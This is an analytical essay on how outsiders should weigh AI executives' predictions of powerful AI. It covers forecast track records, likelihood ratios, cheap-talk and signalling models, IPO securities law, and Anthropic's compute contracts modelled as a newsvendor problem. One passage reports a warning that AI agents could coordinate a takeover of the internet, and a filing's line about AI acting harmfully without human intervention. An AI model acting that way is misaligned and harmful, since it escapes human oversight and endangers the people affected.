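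Many graders are also careless with the wording of predictions. Wilkins, in *Exactly Six Months Ago*, wrote that Amodei had predicted AI could write "essentially all" code in three months, when Amodei had said twelve months and qualified it with "may." Keenable also counted the twelve-month statement as a miss. It acknowledges that some of its entries, including Altman's "might" and Zuckerberg's goals, are not cleanly falsifiable, but still includes them in its totals.

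The evidence for a grade can also be out of date. ITPro's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's prediction about AI in software development* correctly judged after six months that the industry had not reached 90 percent. But it relied on Google's figure of more than 25 percent from November 2024, before Amodei made the prediction, and on Microsoft's figure of around 30 percent from April 2025. By that autumn Google's share was 50 percent. The newer figure wouldn't have changed the grade, but it would have made the error look smaller.

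Some scoring errors favour the executive who made the prediction. The headline of The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* used the looser estimate by Anthropic's leadership, but the measured share in the same company report was just over 80 percent. A reader who checked only the headline would have recorded the prediction as fulfilled several months too early.

Most lists also don't compare the speaker with anyone else, but Redwood Research attempted to. It interpreted Amodei's range as a 65 percent chance that the prediction would come true within six months, which left 35 percent for what actually happened. It thought its own forecast would have beaten his by a little over one bit, a clear but not overwhelming margin. A forecast that much better would have given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability, or a bit over 70 percent.

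Redwood Research then guessed that the real delay would be 9 to 15 months from the date of the prediction. Anthropic's figures suggest it took 14 to 18 months, so Redwood was probably somewhat early too. A hypothetical sceptic who said in March 2025 that Anthropic would need five years to reach 90 percent would also have been wrong. It took 18 months instead of 60, so she would have been off by a factor of 3.3, slightly worse than Amodei if one counts from the six-month end of his range. No list of missed deadlines would include her before her deadline of March 2030, and by then her prediction would seem to have come true.

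### From products to powerful AI

The coding forecast is the most useful entry for judging Amodei's claims about powerful AI, because it concerned a capability rather than a release date. It came true 12 to 15 months late. His hunch that a "country of geniuses" will arrive in one to three years puts it between February 2027 and February 2029.

If his dates slip by a fixed amount, adding 12 to 15 months gives a range from February 2028 to May 2030. If they slip in proportion to the time predicted, multiplying that time by 3 to 6 gives February 2029 to February 2044. Both methods put powerful AI after the end of 2027, but they rest on a single forecast, which isn't enough to tell which method is right. That forecast may also have been unusually bad, since Anthropic's revenue and METR's time horizons both rose faster than people at the company had predicted.

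Powerful AI also differs from a share of code in ways that probably make it arrive later. Anthropic could raise Claude's share of the code by having its engineers use Claude more, and that share could pass 90 percent while people still did the hardest work. A system must meet every part of Amodei's definition to count as powerful AI, so the part that takes longest determines the date. Even for code, Anthropic took roughly a year to go from about half to 90 percent, based on Redwood Research's estimate for autumn 2025 and the prospectus figure for September 2026.

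Amodei's confidence seems to have fallen. In March 2025 he gave a "70 or 80 percent" chance that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years, or by March 2029 at the latest. Eleven months later he gave about even odds for nearly the same deadline. He was speaking informally both times, so the change may partly reflect loose wording.

Musk's record on self-driving cars is a good reason to discount his other dates. It is less relevant to Amodei's, but it does matter for the part of powerful AI that requires controlling laboratory equipment, because that task, like driving, requires a system to cope with unexpected events in the physical world.

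Amodei's record justifies putting the probability of powerful AI by the end of 2027 below the 22 to 45 percent that his hunch implied, but it is too short to show how far below. The record applies more directly to his forecast that AI will do software engineering from end to end by February 2028, and to his other claims about programming, because an earlier prediction he made about programming came true about a year late.

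## Allow for what the speaker knows and what the speaker gains

A record of past forecasts helps an outsider correct an executive's dates. How much a new statement should change the outsider's mind also depends on whether the executive would have made it regardless of what she knew. If the head of an AI company tells every audience that powerful AI is two years away, whatever her engineers report, an investor who hears it again learns nothing about when it will arrive.

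The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a chief executive would say that a capability will arrive "within two years" with probability 0.9 if it will, and with probability 0.7 if it won't. The ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. An outsider who gave the capability a 20 percent chance of arriving in that time would expect to hear a true "within two years" 18 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.9) and a false one 56 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.7). Once the executive has said it, the chance that it is true is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.56), so the outsider's estimate rises from 20 to about 24 percent.

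Her silence would be more informative. She would stay silent with probability 0.1 if the capability is coming and 0.3 if it isn't, so the outsider's belief would fall to 0.02/0.26, or about 8 percent.

An executive who repeats a claim in ten interviews, for the same reasons each time, has supplied little more than one piece of evidence. The outsider should therefore not apply the ratio once for each interview, which would raise the 20 percent to about 75 percent.

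The 0.7 is hard to estimate, but the speaker's record helps. Musk postponed his date for superhuman AI by a year once the deadline was close. He seems likely to name a near date whether or not it is right, so his ratio is close to 1.

The ratio depends on both what the speaker knows and how honestly she reports it. Suppose her private information points to the capability arriving within two years 70 percent of the time when it is coming and 40 percent of the time when it isn't. If she always gives her honest opinion, hearing "within two years" raises an outsider's belief from 20 percent to 30 percent. But if she also says "within two years" 60 percent of the time when she privately expects a delay, she says it with probability 0.88 if the capability is coming (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6) and 0.76 if it isn't (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6). The outsider's belief then rises only to 22 percent.

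### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether it is true or false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a listener can learn from it. In their model, a well-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender never reveals the exact truth, but at most a range that contains it.

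Lecture slides from Duke University (2025) use a version of the model simple enough to apply to AI. Applied this way, the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely, where 0 means powerful AI is decades away and 1 means it is months away. An investor wants to act on the true number, but the executive wants him to act on a number higher by b.

If b is 0.1, she can credibly send only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3." The investor acts on the middle of the range, which is 0.15 after the low message and 0.65 after the high one. If she knows the truth is exactly 0.3, she wants him to act on 0.4, which is halfway between those two values, so she doesn't care which message she sends. If the truth is lower, 0.15 is closer than 0.65 to the value she wants him to act on, so she admits that AI is further away. The cut-off is 0.5 − 2b, so once b reaches 0.25, the low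 range disappears and her messages carry no information.

In this example "soon" covers 70 percent of the possibilities and "later" only 30 percent, so the investor learns more from "later."

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a speaker can reveal everything she knows if she and the listener want the same thing, but the listener learns nothing from what she says if one always loses what the other gains. AI executives and their investors fall between these extremes, because both lose if the company buys far too much compute, but only the executive benefits when a new investor overpays. An executive's interests are much closer to her engineers' when she tells them which date to plan for, so that date is usually better evidence than one she gives on a podcast.

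In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), Michael Spence explained how an action can convey information that talk can't. Employers in his model can't see which applicants are productive. Suppose they pay 2 to applicants with a certain amount of schooling and 1 to the rest, and that the schooling costs productive people 0.75 and unproductive people 1.5. Only productive people gain by getting the schooling, so employers can rely on the diploma even if the school taught nothing useful.

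A costly signal therefore has to cost a bluffer more than the bluff would bring in, but still be worthwhile for someone who means it. An advertising campaign fails this test because it costs an executive the same whether or not she believes her date. A penalty for being wrong works better. Suppose an executive could raise the value of her shares by $50 million by promising to give up $100 million if powerful AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2027. If she thinks the chance of success is 80 percent, her expected penalty is $20 million, which is less than she gains, so she makes the promise. If she thinks it is 10 percent, her expected penalty is $90 million, so she doesn't make it.

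An ordinary interview carries no such penalty. A large compute contract comes closer to carrying one, but a company may sign it for reasons unrelated to a date.

### What executives know

The heads of AI companies see test results for models that customers won't get for months. They also have internal data on how their staff use AI, and they know when new computing capacity should come into service. Outsiders have sometimes confirmed what these executives said. For example, METR's estimate of the speed-up inside Anthropic was close to the company's private estimate.

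This advantage shrinks for later dates. An executive talking about early 2027 may be describing a model that has already finished training, in which case she is partly reporting what she has seen. For 2029, she has to guess about models that nobody has designed yet.

Access doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The head of Claude Code, for example, overestimated how much of his own company's code AI was writing.

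Research on executives in other industries suggests that sincere ones are often much too sure of themselves. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) used a survey that asked financial executives for a range they were 80 percent confident would contain the stock market's return. The survey collected more than 13,300 forecasts over ten years, and the actual return fell within the range only 36 percent of the time. Executives who were overconfident about the market were also overconfident about their own companies, and companies with overconfident executives invested more.

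The head of an AI company should be better at forecasting her own models than anyone is at predicting the stock market, which nobody does well. Still, an outsider should widen any narrow range she gives. Amodei, who gives even odds for one to three years, already allows for more error than the executives in the survey did.

*Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) compared managers' forecasts of their companies' annual earnings with those of outside analysts. Managers were more accurate when earnings depended on decisions that outsiders found hard to anticipate, such as what to do about unusually large inventories, and analysts were more accurate when earnings moved with the wider economy. By analogy, Amodei should be better at predicting when Anthropic will finish its next model than when large companies will pay for it. His predictions of when powerful AI will arrive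 should fall between the two in reliability, because its arrival depends partly on research that nobody has done yet.

AI executives are also a self-selected group, because people who believe that powerful AI is near have more reason to start or join an AI company. Suppose that only 5 percent of experts expect it within three years and that all the companies' founders come from this group. Every chief executive could then sincerely say "three years", and their agreement would be no evidence of whether the other 95 percent were wrong.

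### What they gain and what they risk

Money is the easiest gain to measure. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each, and the 956 million sold by the company itself brought in about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). The price was above the planned range of $70 to $78 and valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Amodei's 1.3 percent stake was worth $19.8 billion at that price, according to Forbes' calculations reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). If a change in investors' expectations moves the share price by 10 percent, the value of his stake changes by almost $2 billion.

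Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, according to figures thezvi took from the prospectus. This weakens the suspicion that Amodei had to exaggerate to keep the company alive, but Anthropic has also promised to pay several times that amount for compute.

A near date also attracts staff. A researcher with several offers may choose the company she thinks is about to succeed and accept more of her pay in shares. Customers who expect AI to take over their accounting next year have a reason to sign up now. Ministers make time for people they think will soon control a decisive technology. Anthropic put its forecast of powerful AI in a submission to the White House for this kind of audience.

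But predicting an early date can also frighten people. Anthropic warned investors that a serious accident with any company's AI could cause a public backlash and "sweeping regulatory responses," according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. An executive who persuades people that AI will soon replace their jobs may get stricter laws instead of more customers.

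The other main risk is to the speaker's credibility. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic listed Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business. This should make him more careful, but predicting an early date helps a speaker immediately and hurts only later, if the date is missed. An executive who says "ten years" while her rivals say "two" may lose recruits this month. If she says "two" and is wrong, critics have to wait two years to show it, and she can defend herself if she originally said "could".

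Shareholders would also find it hard to punish Amodei. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, held by a company that the seven co-founders organised. Outside investors therefore could not vote him out by themselves. The board could still act against him, because an independent trust can elect a majority of the directors.

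A likelihood ratio between 1 and 1.5 is reasonable for a routine interview statement that powerful AI is one to three years away. It would raise a 20 percent belief to 27 percent at most. A specific claim about a finished model that outside evaluators will soon test deserves a higher ratio, because the executive is more likely to know the answer and a false claim would embarrass her.

### Statements that seem to cut against interest

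In July 2026 Zuckerberg told Meta's staff that AI agents had advanced more slowly than he expected. Meta is spending heavily on AI, so he seems to have had little to gain by saying this. Many of his listeners could also compare his words with their own experience, which made exaggeration harder.

He might still have had other motives. A manager can blame slow progress in the whole field for his own company's disappointing results, or cite it to prepare employees for a change of plan. His remark also depends on how much he had expected, since agents could fall short of his 2025 prediction about Meta's code while still improving quickly. The remark is good evidence that this prediction was at risk of failing, but weaker evidence about the whole industry, because METR later found rapid acceleration at Anthropic.

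Amodei's call in September for slower AI development is harder to interpret. If he was being candid, he was asking for a slowdown that would delay products Anthropic earns money from while it kept paying for compute. Anthropic also took on some of the burden itself by letting METR's staff examine its records and later delaying the initial training of a new model by at least six weeks.

A critic would answer that Amodei's call for a slowdown was good promotion for Anthropic. Warning that a technology is too powerful to develop at full speed implies that one's own product is extraordinarily powerful, and Amodei gave that warning the month before Anthropic filed to sell shares. A slowdown across the industry would also help the leading companies stay ahead. thezvi, who read the filing closely, concluded that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators unilaterally but would slow down only if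 its competitors did too. He also found that the company's core plan was to use AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals if that plan failed.

Both explanations may be partly right, but the argument over Amodei's motives matters little for a forecast about 2027. Someone who calls for a slowdown assumes that progress is fast, which is also what his investors want to hear, so the call doesn't go against his interest on the question of dates. The six-week delay is better evidence, because a company that expected its next model to be harmless would have had less reason to hold it back. But Anthropic could have been worried about a model far short of powerful AI.

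Amodei spoke more clearly against his own interest in February 2026. He gave about even odds of meeting a deadline close to one he had earlier given a 70 or 80 percent chance. Loose wording may explain part of the change, but he had no obvious commercial reason to sound less confident. An outsider should give this change more weight than the September warning.

### Interviews, the prospectus and the law

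Anthropic was less specific about timing in statements that investors could sue over. In September, Amodei warned that AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents in a takeover of the whole internet in as little as six months to a year, Boston 25 News reported. Anthropic's October filing describes a similar danger in a sentence with no deadline: AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention." In a video for prospective investors, Amodei said that "we can create an age of miracles," on the condition that "we do this right," again without a deadline.

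The filing is a registration statement, which includes the prospectus. A company must submit it to the US Securities and Exchange Commission before selling shares to the public. *Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement*, a section of the U.S. Code, lets buyers sue if any part of the statement was untrue or misleading about a material fact when it took effect. They can sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares. Directors and banks can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement. The company has no such defense, and buyers don't have to prove that it meant to deceive them.

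If Anthropic had misstated its revenue and the share price fell from $83 to $60 as a result, a buyer could claim $23 a share. Claims on all 980 million shares in the offering would total about $22.5 billion. Buyers have to sue within a year of discovering the error and no later than November 2029, three years after the offering.

A company isn't automatically liable when its forecast fails. The US Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But a company can still be liable if it leaves out facts and the omission makes its opinion misleading.

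American law has a safe harbor rule that shields companies from some private lawsuits over forward-looking statements, such as revenue projections and management's plans for its products. The U.S. Code's *Application of safe harbor for forward-looking statements* limits this protection to companies that already have to file regular reports, and it excludes statements "made in connection with an initial public offering," a company's first sale of shares to the public.

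Companies respond by leaving forecasts out. Rose finds it unsurprising, in *SPAC Mergers, IPOs, and the PSLRA's Safe Harbor*, that companies going public don't share their projections. The law firm Sidley Austin explained in *IPO Modernization* (2026), a letter to the Commission, that companies and their banks generally remove forward-looking financial information from investor presentations too. The firm advises such companies and wants the Commission to relax the rules, but its description of current practice agrees with Rose's. If a first prospectus contains no revenue forecast or date for powerful AI, an outsider shouldn't conclude that the managers have none.

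Courts offer some protection of their own through the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which a company can use as a defense if it surrounded its forecast with adequate warnings. Venable's *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024) says private companies can use it as well as public ones. Sidley Austin complained that courts apply it differently across jurisdictions.

Companies therefore have good reason to list every danger they can think of. Anthropic devoted 93 of its filing's 335 pages to risks, and SpaceX used 38 of more than 250. An IPO expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* said long lists are common. Anthropic also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) treated that phrase as extraordinary, while thezvi thought the filing played the danger down.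 A company that feared lawsuits would include such a warning even if it thought the risk was small, so the warning is weak evidence of what its managers expect.

The same caution applies to Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company could have been sued for leaving this out if its managers knew the threshold was close. But "may" could mean a low probability or a high one.

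A prospectus is much more useful for facts about the past and present. If Amodei gives a revenue figure in an interview and Anthropic prints a different one in its prospectus, the printed figure deserves more trust because the company is legally liable for it. But liability doesn't make a vague measure precise. Anthropic's figure for Claude's "contributions" to its code is still unclear in a registration statement, because the company didn't define the term.

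The legal position changes in 2027 because Anthropic, as a listed company, has to file regular reports. The safe harbor can then cover new forecasts that aren't connected with the company's first sale of shares. It protects a forecast if the forecast comes with meaningful warnings or if the person suing can't prove that the speaker actually knew it was false. It creates no duty to update a forecast later. Amodei will be able to give investors dates with less legal risk than during the offering, so those dates will be closer to cheap talk. Duke University's slides give managers' earnings forecasts as an example of statements where the safe harbor may keep the consequences of lying small.

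OpenAI has filed to go public and is considering a listing in 2027, according to TheWrap's *Anthropic Prices Blockbuster IPO at $83 a Share, Defying AI Bubble Fears* (2026). Altman's forecasts in connection with that offering will fall outside the legal safe harbor for forward-looking statements. If he stops giving dates for capability gains in the months before the offering, his lawyers' advice would explain his silence about as well as new doubts would, so the silence should hardly change an outsider's estimate of whether the gains will arrive on schedule.

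## Read an AI company's compute contracts as a forecast

Anthropic will owe tens of billions of dollars a year for compute even if powerful AI never arrives, so an outsider might hope to learn more from its orders than from Amodei's interviews. Patel tried this in February 2026, and he and Amodei argued for about twelve minutes over what to infer from the orders.

### What Patel and Amodei disagreed about

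Anthropic had forecast that AI would match Nobel Prize winners by late 2026 or early 2027, but two months before the interview, Amodei had described the company as buying compute more responsibly than its competitors. Patel could not reconcile the two. A system that could do everything a Nobel laureate does would be worth trillions of dollars, he reasoned, so a company that expected one soon would want the biggest data center it could get. He thought Anthropic's caution made more sense for someone who expected slower progress.

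Amodei replied that he was fairly confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly customers would start paying for it. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold every year and was running at about $10 billion a year when 2026 began. If that continued, it would reach $100 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. He could order $1 trillion of compute a year to match, or $5 trillion over a five-year contract. But if revenue reached only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. He had settled on enough compute to cover strong growth, but not another tenfold rise.

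Patel answered that a country of geniuses wouldn't have to wait for customers. If banks and drug companies were slow to use it, it could start its own companies or do AI research for Anthropic. Amodei asked whether $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more than $300 billion. Patel said it would if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei granted that there would be "some gain," but said a company that bought compute for mid-2027 would go bankrupt if the geniuses arrived in mid-2028. He added that nobody could produce $10 trillion of compute by 2027 anyway.

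Patel then took the latest date in Amodei's range and argued that if powerful AI was at most three years away, Anthropic should want $10 trillion of compute by 2029. Amodei responded with figures for the whole industry, which he thought was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and would add about 300 in 2029. At his price of $10 billion to $15 billion a year for each gigawatt, the 2029 capacity would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. Patel guessed about $100 billion a year for Anthropic alone by 2027 or 2028. Amodei said the numbers were too small but wouldn't give his own.

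The $800 billion example overstates Amodei's case. A company that had just increased its sales eightyfold in two years could probably find investors to cover a $200 billion gap. His other example is stronger. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead of tenfold, it would be $250 billion at the end of 2027, and nobody would lend Anthropic $750 billion a year to pay for idle machines. He was right not to order for two more years of tenfold growth.

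Patel was right that Anthropic's orders did not confirm Amodei's dates. He pointed out that someone who thought trillions of dollars in value were ten years away could have bought the same amount of compute. Amodei replied that AI revenue would almost certainly reach trillions of dollars before 2030, but an outsider can't treat this as separate evidence because it is another of his forecasts.

Amodei never fully answered the point about research. An AI that works for its own developer doesn't need a customer's approval. His best reply, which came later, was that each extra dollar of research compute adds less than the one before. Raising the research share of a $100 billion compute budget from 50 to 70 percent would give a model only 1.4 times as much compute, and he might do better by spending the $20 billion on customers or engineers. That argument is persuasive while people supply the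 ideas, but less so if the extra compute would run millions of AIs that are better researchers than anyone Anthropic could hire.

### Compute as a stocking problem

A newsagent who orders papers each evening faces a problem similar to Amodei's. Unsold papers are worthless the next day, but if she orders too few, she loses sales. Economists call this the newsvendor problem.

Let c be the cost of a unit of compute and p the revenue it earns if a customer uses it. One more unit brings a profit of p − c if the demand is there and a loss of c if it isn't. The company should keep adding units until the probability that its capacity will be enough to meet demand reaches

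(p − c)/p.

In an example Amodei gave Patel, $50 billion of compute for serving customers supports $150 billion of revenue. That makes p three times c, so the company should order enough compute to have a 2/3 chance of meeting all demand. But the company also spends another $50 billion on research. If each unit of compute for customers requires a second unit for research, p is only 1.5 times c. The company should then order only enough to have a 1/3 chance of meeting all demand, which means it expects the order will probably be too small.

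Anthropic's accounts are close to the second case. Estimates by Tom's Hardware imply that partner fees and marketing took about 19% of revenue in the first half of 2026. That left about $13.2 billion, roughly 1.5 times its compute costs of $8.95 billion.

The formula treats spare capacity as worthless, but Anthropic can use it for research. If spare compute is worth 40 percent of its cost, the 1/3 rises to about 0.45. Short-notice rental lowers the best level. A company that can rent extra machines for 1.5c loses only 0.5c on each unit it failed to order early, so the best level is 0.5/1.5, or 1/3, even for compute that only serves customers.

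Fear of ruin lowers it further. A company that goes bankrupt loses its future profits along with the money it wasted, so its managers may count each wasted dollar as several. If they count it as k dollars, the formula becomes

(p − c)/(p − c + kc).

If p is 1.5c, the target is 33 percent when k is 1, 20 percent when k is 2 and 10 percent when k is 4.5. Amodei told the DealBook Summit in December 2025 that Anthropic planned around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). If he meant this literally and the research cost is about right, Anthropic was giving a wasted dollar 4.5 times the weight of a gained dollar.

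Under this model, an order is also poor evidence of a capability date. Suppose an executive thinks demand in 2028 will be either ordinary or ten times larger, and the larger demand requires both powerful AI and quick adoption. She thinks powerful AI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in time and, if it does, a 40 percent chance of being adopted quickly, so the larger demand has a 20 percent chance. With p at 1.5c, she should order for the larger demand only if its chance is above 2/3, so she orders for ordinary demand. A rival who expects powerful AI in 2045 but has the same view of ordinary demand would place the same order.

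In this model, Patel's objection is that powerful AI would make p much larger. If a unit of compute running a genius-level AI earned ten times its cost, the executive should order for the larger demand as soon as the chance of that demand exceeded 10 percent. She puts the chance at 20 percent, so only fear of ruin or a shortage of chips would stop her. Much of the disagreement between the two men is therefore about how much money powerful AI would earn in its first year or two.

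### Anthropic's bill for the next year

On November 2, Anthropic disclosed its total compute commitments for the first time. Its amended filing put them at $895.4 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), with about $70 billion due within 12 months (Boston 25 News, *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*). Eight days later, Anthropic raised the total to $900.9 billion and the amount due in the year to September 30, 2027 to $70.7 billion. It kept both figures in the final prospectus (EconoTimes, 2026, *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments*).

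Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $71 billion at the end of September and $81 billion a month later, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. Sales at September's pace would cover the next year's bill, though not Anthropic's other costs. Anthropic doesn't need a more capable model to pay this bill, so the commitment is almost no evidence of what its managers expect AI to be able to do in 2027.

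The run-rate is less reliable than the revenue in the accounts. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* explains that Anthropic multiplies 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds twelve times its monthly subscription fees. One unusually busy month can therefore raise the run-rate by billions. Multiplying third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion by four gives about $68 billion, slightly less than the $70.7 billion run-rate.

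Amodei had refused to order compute for another year of tenfold growth, but 2026 was nearly one. Anthropic started the year at $10 billion, so tenfold growth meant reaching $100 billion by the end of December. It would reach about $105 billion if growth in November and December matched October's rate of about 14 percent.

Anthropic ran short of machines as a result. In the third quarter it rented $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which it told investors cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts, Rijo reports. Its total compute and infrastructure expense for the quarter was about $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, so about half went to capacity it had not secured under long-term contracts. The rentals helped turn a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a loss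 of $567 million.

Anthropic usually places long-term orders 12 to 18 months ahead, so it had placed its orders for that quarter during 2025. An outsider who read those orders as a forecast of 2026 would have guessed far too low. The stocking model predicts this kind of error, because a company that orders for the 10th or even the 33rd percentile of demand will usually end up short.

### What the later years require

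EconoTimes reports that Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of the total before the end of 2030. Subtracting the first year's $70.7 billion leaves about $381 billion for the 39 months from October 2027, or $117 billion a year.

The table shows the average revenue Anthropic would need over those 39 months. The growth rates are measured from October's $81 billion to the middle of the period, in May 2029.

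| Standard | Average yearly revenue needed | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue equals the committed bill | $117 billion | 16% |
| $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute, as in Amodei's example | $176 billion | 36% |
| $2.08 per dollar, as in the second quarter of 2026 | $244 billion | 54% |

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about twelve times what it was a year earlier, so even the growth in the last row would be a severe slowdown. The company could probably achieve it by selling improved versions of its current products to more customers. The commitments after 2030 are even easier to meet. About $449 billion remains due through 2045, and even if Anthropic had to pay all of it by the end of 2036, the average would be $75 billion a year, less than it already earns.

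The contracts also fall far short of the $1 trillion a year that Amodei said he would need if revenue kept growing tenfold. They average $117 billion a year, much closer to the $100 billion that Patel guessed and Amodei called too small. According to National Law Review, the total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount, which could raise the average.

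An outsider can use Anthropic's compute orders to infer something about what its managers believed about sales. At $1.50 of revenue per dollar of compute, $117 billion of compute supports $176 billion of revenue. If Anthropic ordered for the 10th percentile of its demand forecast, its managers thought there was a 90 percent chance that demand would exceed that level, and if it ordered for the 33rd, they thought the chance was about two in three. The contracts are consistent with either belief, and someone who thinks powerful AI is ten years away could hold either one.

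Spending forecasts imply much more growth than the signed contracts do. Goldman Sachs expects Anthropic's revenue to reach $136 billion in 2027, $442 billion in 2029 and more than $600 billion in 2030, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Launches $100 Billion IPO Worth $1.4 Trillion… Or $1.0 Trillion* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. Goldman expects an operating loss of about $40 billion in 2027, which implies total costs of about $176 billion. If compute keeps its third-quarter share of costs, about 57 percent, Anthropic would spend about $100 billion on it in 2027, well above what it has committed so far. Goldman led the share sale, so it had a reason to be optimistic. But revenue of $442 billion in 2029 would be hard to reach without large gains in capability, so new contracts sized for that revenue would be better evidence of confidence in such gains than the existing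 contracts are.

The signed contracts are very weak evidence that powerful AI will exist by the end of 2027. Their likelihood ratio should be barely above 1, because a company that expected only steady improvement and good sales would have signed most of them too.

### Which payments Anthropic can avoid

The headline total combines firm commitments with amounts Anthropic may never pay. The table lists the largest contracts. The exit terms come from Tom's Hardware, and the later figure for Google comes from *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

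| Supplier | Amount | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion in equipment rent | Only after a default |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | On 90 days' notice, once initial periods end in January and March 2027 |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
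| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | In limited cases, such as missed delivery targets |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | $34.9 billion can lapse if Lambda doesn't secure a building in time |

The cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are among the firmest. Sean notes that Anthropic owes the three companies at least $276.2 billion even if it leaves the machines idle, but pays only as they deliver the capacity. So if a data center is late, Anthropic pays later as well as getting the compute later.

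Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, the AI unit of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is at the other extreme. The rent is about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as the last initial period ended in March, it could leave by about the end of June 2027, after paying roughly $22 billion for December through June, less than a fifth of the advertised $120.5 billion. As evidence of what Anthropic's managers are confident about, the $22 billion counts as a commitment and the rest as an option.

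### When suppliers provide the money

A contract is a weaker signal if someone other than the buyer bears the loss. Seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares alongside its public offering, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026): Google and Nvidia, $10 billion each; AMD, $2.5 billion; Microsoft, Broadcom and Micron, $1 billion each; and TSMC, $500 million. Most of them sell chips or cloud services that Anthropic uses, or supply the companies that do. The new shares generally carry no votes, so the investors gain little control over how Anthropic spends the money.

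Suppliers may also lend or invest more later. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays reporting by Fortune, lists potential financing of $42 billion from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. The total, $77 billion, is about a fifth of what Anthropic has promised to pay the three companies. The suppliers' own money could therefore cover part of these contracts, but customers and other investors would have to pay for most of them.

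Broadcom's share would be convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares, and Anthropic can issue them to cover some of its rent. The interest rate is normally 9 percent, but if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13 percent and Broadcom could convert the notes at 85 percent of the market price, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full $42 billion, the higher rate would cost Anthropic an extra $1.7 billion a year. A penalty for being wrong makes a signal credible, but this penalty is for missing a revenue target, so Anthropic would pay nothing extra if powerful AI came late and sales were good.

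Outside lenders carry some of the risk too. In October, a group that included Bank of America and Blackstone agreed to finance a new company that will buy $63 billion of Broadcom equipment and lease it to Anthropic. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom must cover the difference between the equipment's resale price and 72.5 percent of the debt. For example, if $40 billion were outstanding and the equipment sold for $15 billion, Broadcom would pay $14 billion to reach the guaranteed $29 billion, and the lenders would lose the remaining $11 billion.

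In the stocking model, such arrangements lower k, the weight that Anthropic's managers give to a wasted dollar. With p at 1.5c, a fall in k from 4.5 to 2 raises the best order from the 10th percentile of demand to the 20th, even though nobody at Anthropic has become more optimistic. So a large order that Anthropic pays for with its own cash is better evidence of its managers' beliefs than an equally large one backed by a supplier's guarantee. Broadcom's willingness to give the guarantee is some evidence of its own expectations, but Broadcom also earns money on every chip it sells this way, and Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks it needs such deals to compete with Nvidia.

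Anthropic is also in less danger of ruin than the $900.9 billion suggests. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, and it expected about $104.8 billion from the two share sales. If it had no other costs, that money could cover the committed compute bills into 2029 without any revenue. Its other costs reduce that margin, but the managers haven't staked the company's survival on a breakthrough in 2027.

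### Musk rents out his machines

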